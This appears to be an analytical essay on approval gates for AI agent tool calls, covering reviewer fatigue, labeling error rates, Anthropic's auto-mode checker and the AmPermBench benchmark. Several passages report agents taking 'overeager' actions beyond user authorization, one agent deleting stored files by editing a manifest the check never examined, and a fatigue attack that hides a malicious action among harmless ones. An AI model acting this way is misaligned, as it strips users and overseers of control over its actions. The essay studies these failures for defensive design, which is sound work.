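A strict cap on misses can lead to many unnecessary prompts. One of the datasets that Tong and colleagues used contained 6,365 observations, and only 60 of them preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. They suggested accepting a cap of 20 percent on missed killings to keep false alarms at or below 40 percent of the peaceful cases. A host with a similarly weak classifier might prompt for 40 percent of harmless tools and still miss one destructive tool in five.

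*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) reduces such errors by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. This could work well for tools, because a person could read an undecided tool's code once instead of answering a prompt on every call. But a classifier can also keep its error rate low by leaving most tools undecided, and then someone has to read a lot of code.

Standard conformal risk control can't directly cap the total cost of prompts and accidents, because it requires a quantity that never rises as the host becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but total cost falls at first and then rises as needless prompts accumulate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for such quantities. The paper extends the method to provide guarantees when the procedure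 for choosing the cutoff is stable, meaning roughly that a little more data would hardly change the result.

Choosing a cap still implicitly puts a value on the harm. If a 5 percent cap makes the host gate every tool with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being destructive, the team is acting as if H were $25,000, given the attentive reviewer and the other figures above. If the team finds that value absurd, it should change the cap. A cap also treats a missed `drop_table` the same as a missed tool that deletes temporary files, so a team may want a separate, stricter cap for its most dangerous tools.

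A cap on missed tools also limits only how often the host fails to prompt the reviewer. If the host gates 95 percent of destructive tools and unwanted calls are spread evenly across all destructive tools, 95 percent of unwanted calls reach the reviewer. If the reviewer stops 13.6 percent of those, about 87 percent of all unwanted calls still run.

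## The threshold when every prompt uses up attention

The formula for p* assumes that a prompt uses up only the few seconds it takes to answer. If reviewers catch less as prompts accumulate, each prompt also weakens their review of other calls. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) described this effect as an externality, the economic term for a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A developer who over-labels `list_tables` loses nothing when the prompt appears, but the user may then approve a bad `drop_table` call from somebody else's server.

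### Adding attention to the rule

Let q(n) be the catch rate on a day with n prompts, and suppose it falls as n grows. Let s be the expected loss from a call that runs without a prompt, which is the p × u × H of the fixed-q rule. Let S be the sum of these losses over all the calls the host already gates. Those calls cost the user

c × n + (1 − q(n)) × S.

Now the host considers gating one more call. The user would pay another c. The reviewer would stop a share q of the new call's expected loss, saving q × s. But the extra prompt also lowers the catch rate for every other gated call by a small amount, written |q′(n)|, and that lets through another |q′(n)| × S. The call merits a prompt only if

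q × s > c + |q′(n)| × S.

When q is constant, the last term is zero and the rule reduces to the earlier one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* discusses a tax on attention, a charge for the harm an interruption does to other uses of the same attention. The last term is the size of that charge for one prompt.

### An invented day

Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 risky calls a day, each with an expected loss of $4, and 60 mild ones, each with an expected loss of 2 cents. A prompt costs 10 cents. The reviewer stops 80 percent of unwanted calls on days with up to 20 prompts. Each prompt beyond that lowers the rate by one percentage point, to a minimum of 20 percent.

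| What the host gates | Prompts | Catch rate | Cost of prompts | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | n/a | $0 | $81.20 | $81.20 |
| The risky calls | 20 | 80% | $2.00 | $17.20 | $19.20 |
| Everything | 80 | 20% | $8.00 | $64.96 | $72.96 |

Prompts for the 60 mild calls could prevent at most $1.20 in losses. They take $6 of the user's time (10 cents each) and use up attention, which leads to another $48 in losses from the risky calls (80 cents per prompt).

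The fixed-q rule would also have left the mild calls ungated, since a 10-cent prompt costs more than the 2-cent loss it could prevent. The two rules give different results for calls with moderate expected losses. At 20 prompts, the fixed-q rule gates any call with an expected loss above 12.5 cents, while the adjusted rule gates only those above about $1.13. If each of the 60 mild calls instead had an expected loss of 50 cents, the fixed-q rule would gate all 80 calls at a total cost of $96, while gating only the 20 risky calls would cost $48.

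In the earlier example, where one call in 1,000 was unwanted and lost $5,000, the threshold for p rises from 2.5 to 22.5 percent. For `archive_orders`, p is 30 percent, so it still gets a prompt.

Using a single catch rate for the whole day is a simplification. If attention fades prompt by prompt, each prompt harms only the reviews after it, so S should include only the calls still to come. With risky and mild calls in random order, gating everything would then cost about $43 instead of $73. A needless prompt would also do more harm at nine in the morning than at five in the afternoon.

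### When there are too many risky calls

Now suppose every call is risky, with an expected loss of $4. The table shows how much loss the same reviewer prevents.

| Prompts in the day | Catch rate | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | $64 |
| 50 | 50% | $100 |
| 80 | 20% | $64 |
| 125 | 20% | $100 |

With 80 risky calls, the shop does better to gate 50 than all 80, but it needs some other protection for the remaining 30. Past 80 prompts, the total loss prevented rises again because the catch rate has stopped falling. With several hundred risky calls a day, gating everything would prevent more loss than stopping at 50, even though the reviewer misses four unwanted calls in five. A host that applies the rule one call at a time can therefore settle on the wrong number of prompts, so it should compare total costs at several values of n.

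The value of n should count all the prompts a person sees, whichever agent they come from. If a user runs four agents and each sends 20 risky calls for approval, each host appears to be within the reviewer's limit, but the user gets 80 prompts. The four gates together then prevent $64 of losses, the same amount one gate would prevent alone.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem in which several agents have clarifying questions for one person who is only sometimes available. It shows that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal, because which question should be answered first depends on all the others waiting. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and in synthetic tests its average loss was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person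 always answers correctly, so it covers the delay that an extra question causes but not the mistakes.

### Turan's simulation

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea of a reviewer who tires to approving agent actions. Turan labeled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should be blocked. Many were chosen because they were ambiguous or disguised. Turan then assigned a cost to each outcome.

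| Turan's label | Action runs at once | Action goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score, and a person reviewed every action at or above a cutoff. Under these error penalties, and assuming a reviewer who never tires, the best policy was to send almost everything to review, because the scores were so poor that catching every dangerous action meant flagging nearly every safe one too. The 50-to-1 ratio in the table, which Turan chose, also favors this result.

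Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches everything until the number of prompts exceeds the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each additional prompt, to a minimum of 20 percent.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
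| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions pass at the best setting, compared with 47 when the reviewer sees everything. Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

The 64 percent is not a setting to copy either, because two thirds of the actions in this collection are dangerous by Turan's definition. A host that sends 64 percent of them sends about as many actions as there are dangerous ones. In ordinary use, where Anthropic's model judged 0.8 percent of calls irreversible, the best share would probably be far smaller. Turan's definition is also broad, since it includes the 52 actions that only needed approval, many of which an attentive reviewer might rightly have approved.

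It isn't even clear which actions belong in the dangerous group. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If people disagree as much as these simulated reviewers, two careful teams could give the same call very different values of s.

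An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a run of harmless ones. If the host asks about 88 percent of harmless actions, 50 of them produce about 44 prompts, well past the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the reviewer then approves the malicious action 40 percent of the time. If the host asks about only 26 percent, the attacker needs roughly 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes. This is one more reason to count the attention used by needless prompts when setting the threshold, though doing so only slows the attack.

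### Deferring to experts who tire

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which a system decides case by case whether a model or a human expert should answer.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for assigning cases to experts who can each handle only a limited number. DeCCaF estimates how likely each expert is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns all the cases at once to minimize the total cost of errors within those limits. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. The simulated analysts' accuracy did not depend on how many cases they had already seen.

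A host could use this as a rough substitute for q(n) by assuming a constant catch rate up to a daily limit and allowing no prompts beyond it. With a limit of 20, it would rank the day's calls by expected loss and ask about the top 20, which produces the $19.20 day. But the host doesn't know the day's calls in advance, so in practice it would need a cutoff based on previous days.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that drops the assumption that the expert's accuracy is constant. FALCON counts the cases sent to the expert. As the count rises, the simulated expert's accuracy first improves with warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. The system learns through reinforcement learning which cases to send while keeping the expert's share of the work within a set range. Its choices have to account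 for the whole sequence of cases, because sending one now makes the expert less accurate later.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume the expert's accuracy stays constant. They tested each method on the fatigue pattern it was trained on. Each score below is a method's accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the expert.

| Simulated expert | Best older method | FALCON | Gain in points |
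|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 78.8 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Tires quickly | 67.4 | 72.4 | 5.0 |

The gain was small when the expert hardly tired, as the adjusted rule predicts when |q′(n)| is close to zero. The comparison with approval gates is inexact because when FALCON doesn't send a case to the expert, an AI classifier decides it, whereas an ungated tool call runs without review. If reviewers at a gate also have a warm-up phase, one who gets a single prompt a week might never be at their best.

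### How much the attention cost matters

The attention cost depends on how steeply the catch rate falls. The table applies several rates of decline to the shop's $80 of risky calls, treating each decline as a straight line. The radiologists' figures come from a 1997 study of mammogram reading that Zhang and colleagues used to check their model. Anthropic measured the testers' figures early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

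| Reviewers | Catch rate | Attention cost per prompt | Smallest loss worth a prompt, fixed q | Smallest loss worth a prompt, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented day | Falls 1 point per prompt from 80% | $0.80 | $0.13 | $1.13 |
| Students rejecting risky apps | 87% to 55% over 71 warnings | $0.36 | $0.11 | $0.53 |
| Radiologists | 78% to 66% over 100 readings | $0.10 | $0.13 | $0.25 |
| Anthropic's testers | 17% to 5% over 50 prompts | $0.19 | $0.59 | $1.72 |

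All three measured declines are less steep than the invented one. At the radiologists' rate, counting the attention a prompt uses up doubles its cost. The fixed-q rule then gives the wrong answer only for calls with expected losses between 13 and 25 cents, so a host that used it would lose little.

Some reviewers may not get worse at all as they review more cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists as they examined mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not measurably change over 200 cases in a row. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the odds of finding a cancer fell by only about 6 percent over 50 cases, a much slower decline than the students'. The specialists also got faster and called back fewer healthy women for unnecessary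 tests.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies have exaggerated the decline, since nobody in them can really miss a cancer. That objection applies to Anthropic's testers too. But the specialists had chosen this work, set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. I expect a steeper decline among developers who answer prompts while trying to do something else.

Reviewers may instead catch little even when fresh. If the shop's reviewer caught 17 percent of unwanted calls on a day with 20 prompts and 5 percent on a day with 80, gating only the risky calls would cost $69.60 and gating everything would cost $85.14. Gating everything would cost more than the $81.20 for no gate at all, so the extra prompts are still a mistake. But dropping them would save less than $16, compared with almost $54 for the attentive reviewer, and most of the loss from having no gate would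 remain.

If people already see few prompts, cutting more may also save time without reducing the number of unwanted actions they approve. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts approved about as many unwanted actions as people who saw 18. This is consistent with a curve that stays flat for the first 20 prompts, like the invented one.

### Measuring q(n)

Approval records can't supply the curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of code written by humans did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more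 lenient in general.

The data fit either fading attention (a falling q) or a constant q with better code. Yu and colleagues lean toward fading attention, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during those seven months, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on.

To separate the two, a host would have to plant calls that the user ought to refuse, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. The host would randomize how many ordinary prompts come before the planted one, so that quick clickers don't distort the result, and record how many wanted calls people refuse. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points at each of five positions would take up to about 1,900 planted prompts. Ideally, each person would see no more than one, so that people don't start looking for them.

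Someone also has to decide what n counts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 112 clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept one. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. If approval prompts work similarly, ten prompts during one task could do more harm than ten spread over a day. However, a clinician can be right to ignore a reminder, so acceptance isn't the same as a catch rate.

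The count also has to account for breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that after a short break, the specialists only partly returned to the slower, more cautious reading they began the day with. The counter should therefore go down after a break, but not to zero.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need a curve chosen in advance. It adjusts how much it defers to an expert based on whether the expert's recent answers were correct, so it can follow a decline before lunch and a recovery afterward. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than a standard method that ignores time. But it learns only from cases it sent to the expert, and only if someone later checks the answers. A host seldom gets feedback on whether an approval was a mistake. And once the host stops sending prompts to a reviewer who seems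 tired, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered.

Until someone measures the curve, a team can calculate how steep it would have to be to change a decision. A prompt stops being worthwhile when

|q′(n)| = (q × s − c) / S.

A call to `archive_orders` has an expected loss of $1.50. With $80 of other risky calls and a reviewer who catches 80 percent, asking is worthwhile if each prompt lowers the catch rate by less than 1.4 percentage points. Every decline in the table is smaller than that, so the host should ask. With a reviewer who catches 17 percent, the break-even decline is only 0.19 points. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 0.24 points per prompt, and at that rate asking would cause a slight net loss.

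## Error rates of automatically inferred labels

To apply the threshold, a host needs an estimate of p, but many labeling systems provide only a label, which is sometimes wrong. A team must then use how often the system misses something dangerous and how often it stops something harmless. Tests from 2026 measured both error rates for a language model that labels tools in advance and for automated checks that judge each call as the agent makes it.

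### Labeling 120 tools from their descriptions

In August 2026, Yan tested how well a language model can label a tool from its name, description and schema. The test appears in the same paper as Yan's simulated-day experiment. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labeled each tool by what it can do (one or more actions, such as read, modify, delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment.

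The annotators saw the same metadata as the model, and nobody ran the tools or read their code. So the test measures whether the model interprets a description as people do. If a description doesn't mention that the tool deletes data, the annotators and the model can agree on the wrong label.

The model, Claude Sonnet 5, received the category definitions but no labeled examples. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine its instructions and tested it on the other 100. Its action labels matched the human ones exactly for 69.0 percent of those 100 tools, and it got the main action right for 90.0 percent. Many of its mistakes therefore concerned only a secondary action, but these can still matter. For example, if a tool updates an order and also emails the customer, the model might label only the update.

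Yan compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools.

| Method | How it labels a tool | Exact match | Main action right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the name, description and schema | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | Looks for action words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Permission scope | Sorts the tool into read, write or admin, then assigns the actions that go with that level | 16.7% | 75.8% |
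| Text similarity | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The 72.5 percent slightly overstates the model's performance, because it includes the 20 tools its instructions were based on, and the model matched 18 of those. The simpler methods fail for different reasons. Permission scopes are too broad, since "write" covers both creating and deleting a calendar event. Text similarity is misleading because the descriptions of `list_orders` and `delete_orders` may share nearly all their words.

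Keyword rules can do much worse on ordinary tools. For their study of servers and hosts, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged a tool if its name contained a destructive verb, it had a destructive hint, or its description mentioned permanent effects. They then listed every tool in 40 code repositories and judged 319 of the 1,519 tools (21 percent) to be destructive. The program had found 188 of those 319 in the code but flagged only 54, so it missed 71 percent of the destructive tools it found.

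### Errors the model is confident about

An exact-match score treats all mistakes alike, so Yan also simulated how the model's labels would affect a user's rules. With a "never" rule for each kind of action, a host using these labels would have allowed 14 percent of the tools the rule covered and blocked 4 percent of the tools it did not cover.

The model also gave each answer a confidence score. Yan tried having the host ask the user whenever the score was below 0.6. This reduced the share of covered tools that ran without review from 14 to 11 percent, but raised the share of needless interruptions from 4 to 7 percent.

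The fallback caught so few mistakes because only 3 of the 120 tools scored below 0.6. Suppose the description of `archive_orders` reads "moves old orders out of the active table", but the tool deletes them. The model could label it "modify" with a confidence of 0.9, because the description fits that category well. The score reflects how clear the description is, and a clear description can be incomplete. Raising the cutoff above 0.9 would catch this tool, but it would also catch every harmless tool the model labeled correctly with the same confidence.

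Yan also had the model label 10 difficult and 10 clear tools ten times each. The labels for the clear tools never changed, but five of the difficult tools received different action labels on different runs. Some of these five still had confidence scores above 0.6, so running the model again can reveal uncertainty that the score doesn't show.

This instability matters more because Yan's system stores the label it gets when it first discovers a tool. If the model recognizes a deletion in seven runs out of ten, the host has a 30 percent chance of storing the wrong label and using it for every later call. Running the model repeatedly can't catch a mistake that it makes every time.

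### When the fallback is worth its prompts

Suppose 21 percent of tools are destructive, as in the repositories that Yao and colleagues examined, and Yan's error rates apply to them. For every 100 tools, the fallback then has these effects:

| | Without fallback | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools missed | 0.14 × 21 = 2.94 | 0.11 × 21 = 2.31 | −0.63 |
| Harmless tools stopped | 0.04 × 79 = 3.16 | 0.07 × 79 = 5.53 | +2.37 |

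The fallback is worthwhile if the net harm from a miss is more than 2.37 / 0.63 ≈ 3.8 times the burden of a needless prompt. The net harm is the loss that a prompt would have prevented, minus the burden of that prompt.

The fallback adds prompts for three tools, of which 0.63, or 21 percent, are destructive, so the added prompts are worthwhile if the threshold p* is below 21 percent. In the earlier example with a $5,000 loss, p* was 2.5 percent for the attentive reviewer and 15 percent for the weak one, so the fallback is worthwhile for both. With a $500 loss, it isn't worthwhile even for the attentive reviewer, whose threshold is 25 percent.

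The tools that still run without a prompt are a bigger problem. Of about 76, 2.31 are destructive, and that rate of 3.0 percent is above the attentive reviewer's 2.5 percent threshold. When an unwanted call costs $5,000, these labels aren't reliable enough to exempt any tool from the gate, unless the host can find a safer group among the 76.

This calculation combines two sets of tools, and Yan's set was deliberately hard, so a typical collection might have fewer misses. It also assumes people use every tool equally often. If each harmless tool gets ten times as many calls as each destructive one, the fallback causes ten times as many needless prompts, and the break-even rises from 3.8 prompts to 38.

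### Anthropic's two-stage check

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. The check labels each call instead of each tool, so it can allow one shell command and block another. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without it.

For the remaining calls, a language model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it decides again, this time after reasoning. Both stages use the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the model toward approval.

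Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real calls by its employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | Benign calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Labeling the command as destructive would not have prevented this mistake.

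The reasoning stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 1,000 calls, the stage prevents

999 × (0.085 − 0.004) ≈ 81 false blocks

and adds

1 × (0.17 − 0.066) ≈ 0.10 misses.

Dividing the two gives about 780, so the reasoning stage is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of dangerous calls. If one call in 100 is dangerous, the break-even ratio falls to about 77.

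The break-even also depends on few actions. The 10.4-point difference in misses amounts to about five of the 52 overeager actions. The break-even would be about 1,600 false blocks if the true difference were 5 points and about 400 if it were 20. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 percent figure alone runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

A false block usually costs little, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. If each one costs 10 cents in time and computing, 780 of them cost $78. With an average loss of $5,000 per miss, the quick filter alone would be the better choice.

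But each false block does more harm when there are many of them. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, the agent would reach 20 after about 235 checked calls, compared with 5,000 at 0.4 percent. Users might also switch the check off. If more than about 11 percent of them did so because of the extra blocks, and their agents were as risky as everyone else's, a larger number of dangerous calls would get through overall with the quick filter than with the two stages.

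Anthropic has since tried to reduce the misses. For its August 2026 announcement, it worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

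Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real traffic, and its announcement gives no new false-block rate. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, which it considers evidence that the check is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that number, since at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one.

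### Why accuracy is a poor summary

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It gives the same weight to a needless block and a deleted database, and it changes with the mix of cases in the test. The table applies Anthropic's March error rates to two mixes.

| | Dangerous calls caught | Accuracy if 1 in 1,000 calls is dangerous | Accuracy if half are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0% | 99.9% | 50% |
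| Quick filter alone | 93.4% | 91.5% | 92% |
| Both stages | 83% | 99.6% | 91% |

A check that never blocks anything has the highest accuracy on a realistic mix, while the quick filter narrowly beats the two stages on an even mix. Each check's error rates are the same in both columns, so a team that chose a check by accuracy would be basing its choice on the composition of the test set.

The share of calls that are dangerous also determines how often a block is correct. If half the calls are dangerous, more than 99 percent of the blocks by the two stages together are correct. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, that falls to about 17 percent, and to 1 percent for the quick filter alone. A person asked to review the quick filter's blocks would then see about 90 good calls for every bad one.

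*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, gives a real example of how raw agreement can mislead. A person and a language model each judged whether a simulated user had behaved correctly in 100 sessions, and they agreed 77 percent of the time. The person passed 90 of the sessions, so a judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed with the person 90 percent of the time. On the chance-corrected scale used for Turan's simulated reviewers, the model's agreement with the person was only 0.14.

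Reporting the miss rate and the false-block rate separately avoids this problem, since neither depends on the share of dangerous cases in the test. Both still depend on how hard the cases are.

### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately difficult cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name. For each request, a fixed policy specifies which items the agent may change.

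The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected items outside the policy. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. It also blocked 19.8 percent of the permitted actions. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8 percent of tasks safely, hardly better than the 29.7 percent without any checks.

Part of the problem was that the check never examined 93 of the actions. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed what was in storage. Auto mode allows such edits because developers can normally review and reverse them with version control. Here, an edit had the same effect as deleting the stored file, so a label suited to ordinary source code understated the risk.

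Even on the 160 actions it examined, the check missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones. When a request concerned live systems instead of development systems, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. The change came mostly from blocking more actions of both kinds rather than from distinguishing between them more accurately.

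Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the cases were impossible to judge from the request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the benchmark on three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' checks approved between 54 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions, but 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

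Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that said whose items the agent could change and where. On those 132 actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. Most of the original misses were therefore cases where the check hadn't been given the rule, and a careful person reading the same request might have approved those actions too.

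The study also shows why a low miss rate can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, it missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10. The improvement came entirely from the model refusing to answer at the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the check wrongly blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23.

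### Agreeing on what a tool does, but not on its risk

All these error rates depend on someone deciding which tools or actions are dangerous. People often find it easier to agree on what a tool does than on whether it is dangerous. Yan's three annotators had an agreement of 0.88 on the kind of action. On the same scale, Turan's simulated reviewers reached only 0.52 on whether an action was safe to run, though the two groups judged different cases.

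In a study by Yao and colleagues, two language models labeling the same tools agreed almost perfectly (0.93) on whether and how a server confirms a call, but less well (0.70) on whether the tool is destructive. Two people checked a sample, and their joint answers agreed with the models' labels at 0.96 on confirmation and 0.75 on destructiveness. In all five disagreements about destructiveness, the models had labeled a tool destructive, but the people considered its action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless.

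Finer risk levels are even harder to infer. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated 6,108 tools from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical). The models' agreement was 0.86 on a collection with standardized descriptions but 0.52 on one with vaguer descriptions. A person also rated 150 of the tools and matched the published label for 60 percent of them. Most of the large disagreements were over tools that might access personal, financial or health data but whose descriptions didn't make this clear. In those cases, the person chose the more cautious rating.

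More context can help annotators agree. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents behave in risky situations, annotators saw the whole scenario and detailed definitions. All three agreed on whether an action was safe in 70 of 84 cases, and on the type of action in 54 of 77. The researchers also dropped several ambiguous cases, which may have made agreement easier.

A reader can't tell from the description of `archive_orders` whether the shop has a backup or who still needs the old orders, so two people can agree that the tool deletes rows and still disagree about whether it should need approval.

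## Whether an unlabeled tool should count as dangerous

A host that doesn't classify tools itself must rely on hints from their authors. Many authors provide none, so the host needs a default. The cautious default is MCP's own, which treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive, so the host asks the user before running it. Under the optimistic default, the host asks only about tools whose authors declared them destructive.

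### The argument from fail-safe defaults

The case for caution is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for systems that guard data. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to permit it. If such a system wrongly refuses someone, that person complains and the mistake is soon found, whereas normal use may never reveal that a permissive system wrongly let someone in.

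When an author forgets to label a harmless tool, a cautious host shows a needless prompt, which users notice. Saltzer and Schroeder's default also made errors that users notice, but it refused access, and a refusal works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A cautious host usually asks a person, who can approve the call without reading it or switch the prompts off. The argument for assuming the worst therefore holds only if a missed destructive call does far more harm than a needless prompt, the reviewer stops a useful share of unwanted calls, and users leave the prompts on.

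Another principle in the same paper gives a reason to doubt the last premise. Psychological acceptability calls for protection so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A host violates this principle if it interrupts people for every lookup, but letting unlabeled tools run violates the earlier principle. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so the paper doesn't settle which principle should take priority.

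### How many tools have no label

The default matters because many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports on a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own machine, drawn from the public registry. The researcher tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying a password, and 195 ran. Those servers had 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8 percent) had no hints.

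Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none. A missing hint therefore usually means that the author doesn't use hints, not that the author was unsure about that tool. In the researcher's earlier, hand-picked sample of well-known servers, only 41.5 percent of tools lacked hints, so studies of popular servers make labeling look more common than it is.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, of which only 26.0 percent had no hints. But a single publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2 percent had no hints. The large publisher seems to have used a template that marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. This combination appears on 39.9 percent of all the tools but only 7.3 percent of those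 from other publishers. The template may well be right for most of the tools it was applied to, but the hints aren't evidence that anyone examined each tool.

A third collection, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), had the lowest coverage, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

Only 3.1 percent of the tools in the census have an applicable destructive hint. If a host asked the user about tools without hints as well as those declared destructive, it would ask about at least nine times as many tools.

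### What 41 hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues studied how real hosts handle such tools. They used a program to flag 366 possibly destructive tools in 1,000 code repositories from the MCP registry, and language models judged 269 of them destructive. The researchers also had AI agents read the source code of 41 open-source hosts to trace what each does before an ordinary tool call. Of these, 25 were applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 were software kits for building agents.

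| Default before an ordinary tool call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Asks the user, with a few exceptions | 7 |
| Decides from the tool's hints (Codex) | 1 |
| Has a language model decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits. The makers of the kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with them, and 12 of the kits provide a way to add it. A destructive hint changed nothing in 39 hosts, because seven request approval with or without the hint and these 32 ignore it.

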